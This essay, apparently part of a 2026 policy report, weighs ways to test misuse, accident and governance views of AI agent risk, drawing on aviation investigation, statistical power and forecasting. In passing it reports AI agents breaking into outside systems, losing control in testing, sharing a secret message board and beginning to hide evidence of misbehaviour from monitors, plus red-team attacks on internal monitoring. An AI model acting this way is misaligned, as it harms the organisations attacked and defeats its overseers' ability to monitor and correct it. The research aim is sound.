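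The main flaw is that developers control access. The outside team that studied the July breach used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing, by its own estimate, but could not run the model behind most of the attack, as commenters point out under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong. In November 2026 OpenAI announced four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information and will choose which staff Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If a company chooses who is interviewed, investigators will probably find more technical faults than management faults, which would make the accident view look stronger than it is.

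Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is already investigating Anthropic's incidents. Apollo's four-month period should end in spring 2027. Each full investigation takes weeks or months, so a few dozen comparable cases are unlikely before 2028.

### What aviation does

In US aviation, investigating accidents is separate from punishing anyone for them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). It can compel evidence, and airlines have to preserve wreckage and records. But it doesn't write or enforce safety rules, and US law bars the use of its reports on causes in lawsuits for damages.

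National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigations examine much more than the pilots' actions. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board's final report made 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA’s safety management system* (2026) reports that the board also faulted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. Investigators who can make 74 findings about one event don't have to choose the pilots, the equipment or the management as the single cause.

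The NTSB can't make anyone act on its findings. In February 2026 it complained that a House bill written in response to the collision would not implement many of the board's recommendations (NTSB, 2026). Lawmakers revised the bill with the board's help the following month.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of near misses, mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. NASA removes their names and has no power to discipline them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

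These reports reveal hazards, but they can't show how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that NASA itself warns of these limits.

Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for near misses. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, a bill from Senator Edward Markey would create one, along with a five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. The bill is about cybersecurity, so the board could probably investigate a break-in like the one at Hugging Face but not a chatbot's part in a suicide. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a broader federal body modelled on the NTSB. They argue that no US agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate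 such incidents (Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026)).

Aviation's confidential reporting system would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so a report need not reveal who filed it, but a report about a thousand AI agents sharing a secret message board would identify the company and perhaps the team. A protected channel would still help researchers who don't know how much they may tell an outside evaluator. If Congress created an investigative board in 2027, it would be unlikely to issue its first findings before 2028.

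### Comparing developers

The most direct test of the governance view is whether well-run developers have fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use. Researchers would need a count of each developer's serious incidents, the hours its agents worked and some rating of its governance. They would also have to compare models of similar ability.

Incident counts are almost useless for telling the views apart without usage figures. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and security flaws. In 92 of them, an attack seen in real use did actual harm, and in 87 a failure with no attacker did. These similar totals are weak evidence that misuse and accidents are equally large risks, because, as Kumar and colleagues stress, the collection reflects what people chose to disclose. Harm occurred in 54 per cent of the cases involving fully autonomous systems, compared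 with 8 per cent of those involving simple assistants. That gap supports the accident view less than it seems to, because security researchers had supplied many of the records on assistants by demonstrating flaws that had not yet hurt anyone.

Even with usage figures, there are too few serious incidents. Suppose that two developers' agents do the same amount of similar work, and that developer B has twice developer A's incident rate. Any given incident then has a 2/3 chance of being B's, whereas the chance would be 1/2 if the rates were equal. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power). The standard approximation gives the number of incidents they need:

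- Allowance for false alarms: 1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) = 0.980
- Allowance for missing a real difference: 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3) = 0.396
- Difference to detect: 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.167
- Incidents needed: ((0.980 + 0.396) / 0.167)² ≈ 68

Other common formulas give results from the low 60s to the low 70s. If B did only a tenth as much work as A, the number would rise to about 134.

About six break-ins at outside organisations are publicly known, three by OpenAI's agents (Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and a New South Wales government body) and three by Anthropic's. With six incidents, only a 6–0 split between the companies would be statistically significant, and if one company's rate were double the other's, that split would occur about 9 per cent of the time. METR has documented 44 less serious incidents at four developers. Even if all 44 had come from two equally busy companies, the chance of detecting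 a doubled rate would be about 60 per cent. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control during testing would be a large enough sample, but no other developer has published a comparable count.

At six a year, reaching 68 would take more than 11 years. If the yearly number doubled every year from 2026, the total would pass 68 in 2029.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent and that everyone counts them the same way. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face could count as one incident or 700, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open question.

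The main flaw in comparing developers by the incidents they report is that a careful developer finds more of its own failures. If developer A has 20 incidents and detects 80 per cent of them, it reports 16. If developer B has 40 and detects 30 per cent, it reports 12 and looks safer than A, despite having twice as many incidents.

Staged tests could avoid this problem. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, and a team from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR (2026) reports that both exercises found new weaknesses. If testers planted the same few hundred examples of misbehaviour at every developer, they would know the true number and could compare how many each company caught. The results would cover only one part of governance, but they could be ready in 2027.

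### Before and after new duties

Researchers could also test the governance view by measuring each developer's harm per unit of use before and after a duty to report incidents or accept audits begins. They would then compare the change with any change at developers the duty doesn't cover. New York's law starts in January 2027, so a year of data could be available in early 2028. In California, researchers could follow companies as their revenue passes $500 million, the point at which the heaviest duties begin.

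A reporting duty makes companies report more incidents, even if it also makes them safer. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of workplace inspections by using insurance claims. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be harm that victims detect themselves, such as break-ins recorded by the companies whose servers AI agents attack. This measure would miss harm that nobody noticed, but a new reporting law would distort it much less.

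Incident counts are also hard to compare because legal definitions differ. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while California's can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no one has been hurt. Reported incidents could therefore rise in California and fall in Europe without either count being wrong.

Audits bring a different bias, because auditors paid by the companies they audit tend to underreport problems. Duflo and colleagues found this among Gujarat's pollution auditors, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research that found it in financial auditing too. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly and also runs a joint business group with it. If Accenture reported fewer problems each year, outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic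 had improved.

New models also arrive every few months, so researchers will struggle to separate the effect of a law from the effect of a more capable model. The law's effect may also be small. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent after workplace inspections in California, and researchers would need more than 3,000 incidents to detect a fall of that size. They could detect only a very large improvement by 2030.

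### Uplift trials with current models

In the 2025 biology trial, 6.6 per cent of novices succeeded without AI. If the same share did so in a repeat and AI doubled it, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as before, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Extra participants would narrow the estimate of uplift, but comparing AI with the internet alone can't separate the misuse view from the governance view. A better trial would have three randomly assigned groups:

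1. People with the internet only.
2. People who also have the best open-weight model.
3. People who also have the strongest closed model, with its public safeguards on.

A trial could compare how well people do on a task relevant to misuse with the internet alone, an open-weight model or a closed model. It should include people with some training as well as novices. If the open-weight group does much better than the internet-only group, and about as well as the closed-model group, restrictions at closed developers can't do much, which would support the misuse view. If people get round the closed model's safeguards and do far better than everyone else, the developer has added a danger that stronger safeguards might have prevented, which would support the governance view.

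Such trials measure what happens when someone tries, but not how many people will try. They also use harmless stand-in tasks, and developers will have replaced the models by the time the results appear. A biology trial that began in early 2027 could produce results late that year. A hacking trial on isolated networks needs no laboratory and could finish sooner.

### Paired forecasts

A paired forecast is more precise than the Delphi study's question about "pragmatic mitigations" because it names one reform and one measurable harm. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that AI agents do at least $10 million of damage to outside organisations in 2028 if Congress creates an investigation board by the end of 2027, and the chance if it does not. They would then answer the same two questions about attacks by hostile users. The difference within each pair is the effect they expect from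 the board, and comparing the differences shows whether they expect it to reduce accidents or misuse more.

The weakness of this method is that governments tend to pass reforms when things already look dangerous. In this invented example, the reform cuts the risk by 40 per cent whatever the circumstances:

| | Alarming year | Calm year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a year | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the reform passes | 80% | 20% |
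| Risk without the reform | 10% | 2% |
| Risk with the reform | 6% | 1.2% |

If the reform passes, there is an 80 per cent chance that the year is an alarming one. If it fails, the chance is only 20 per cent. An accurate forecaster would therefore give these answers:

- Risk if the reform passes: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1.2% = 5.04%
- Risk if it fails: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The reform seems to make things worse. Organisers can avoid this impression by asking forecasters to suppose that a lottery decides whether the reform happens. A regulator could hold a real lottery by choosing at random which developers to audit first. The organisers could then score the forecasts against what happened at each developer.

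Without a real lottery, one forecast in each pair never gets a score, because the reform either passes or doesn't. Organisers could collect answers within weeks, in early 2027, but couldn't score any until 2029. Until then, the forecasts would be little more than a clearer record of opinion.

### Which results should change minds

The governance view would be less plausible if investigators who were free to question managers found that most serious incidents came without warning and that no known precaution would have stopped them. Equal scores for highly and poorly rated developers in the staged tests would be weaker evidence against it, since the ratings might simply be bad.

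The strongest evidence against the misuse view would be a large trial in which even trained people got little help from current models, including open-weight ones. In hacking, where the misuse view has the most support, it would be no rise in attacks after the release of a capable open-weight model.

Supporters of the accident view would have reason to reconsider if the rate of serious unauthorised actions kept falling over several generations of models while agents gained more access. The monitors would have to be reliable, because the recorded rate would also fall if models got better at hiding their actions. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

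Few results would justify a complete reversal. Suppose someone gives the governance and accident views a 50 per cent chance each, then sees a result that is three times as likely under the accident view as under the governance view. Their confidence in the governance view should fall to 25 per cent. A second, independent result of the same strength would lower it to 10 per cent.

### What perfect data would leave open

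People who measure risks in deaths may still weigh those deaths differently. Suppose everyone accepted these invented numbers:

- Misuse: a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths a year.
- Accidents: 12,000 deaths a year, spread over many small events.

Someone who counts every death equally would put accidents first. Someone who gives a death in a catastrophe more than 1.2 times as much weight, perhaps because a catastrophe could also break the institutions that help people recover, would put misuse first. But if accidents killed 100,000 people a year, that weight would have to be above 10 to put misuse first, and fewer people would defend that. Disagreement about how much weight to give rare extreme harm therefore matters most when the expected death tolls are close, and better data could show whether they are.

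Evidence also can't settle how many stolen dollars are as bad as a fake nude image of a schoolchild, or whether harm to a bystander is worse than harm to a customer who chose to use the product. Even with a perfect record of what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June, people could disagree about whether a reasonable company would have stopped the tests, and so about whether the decision was a governance failure.
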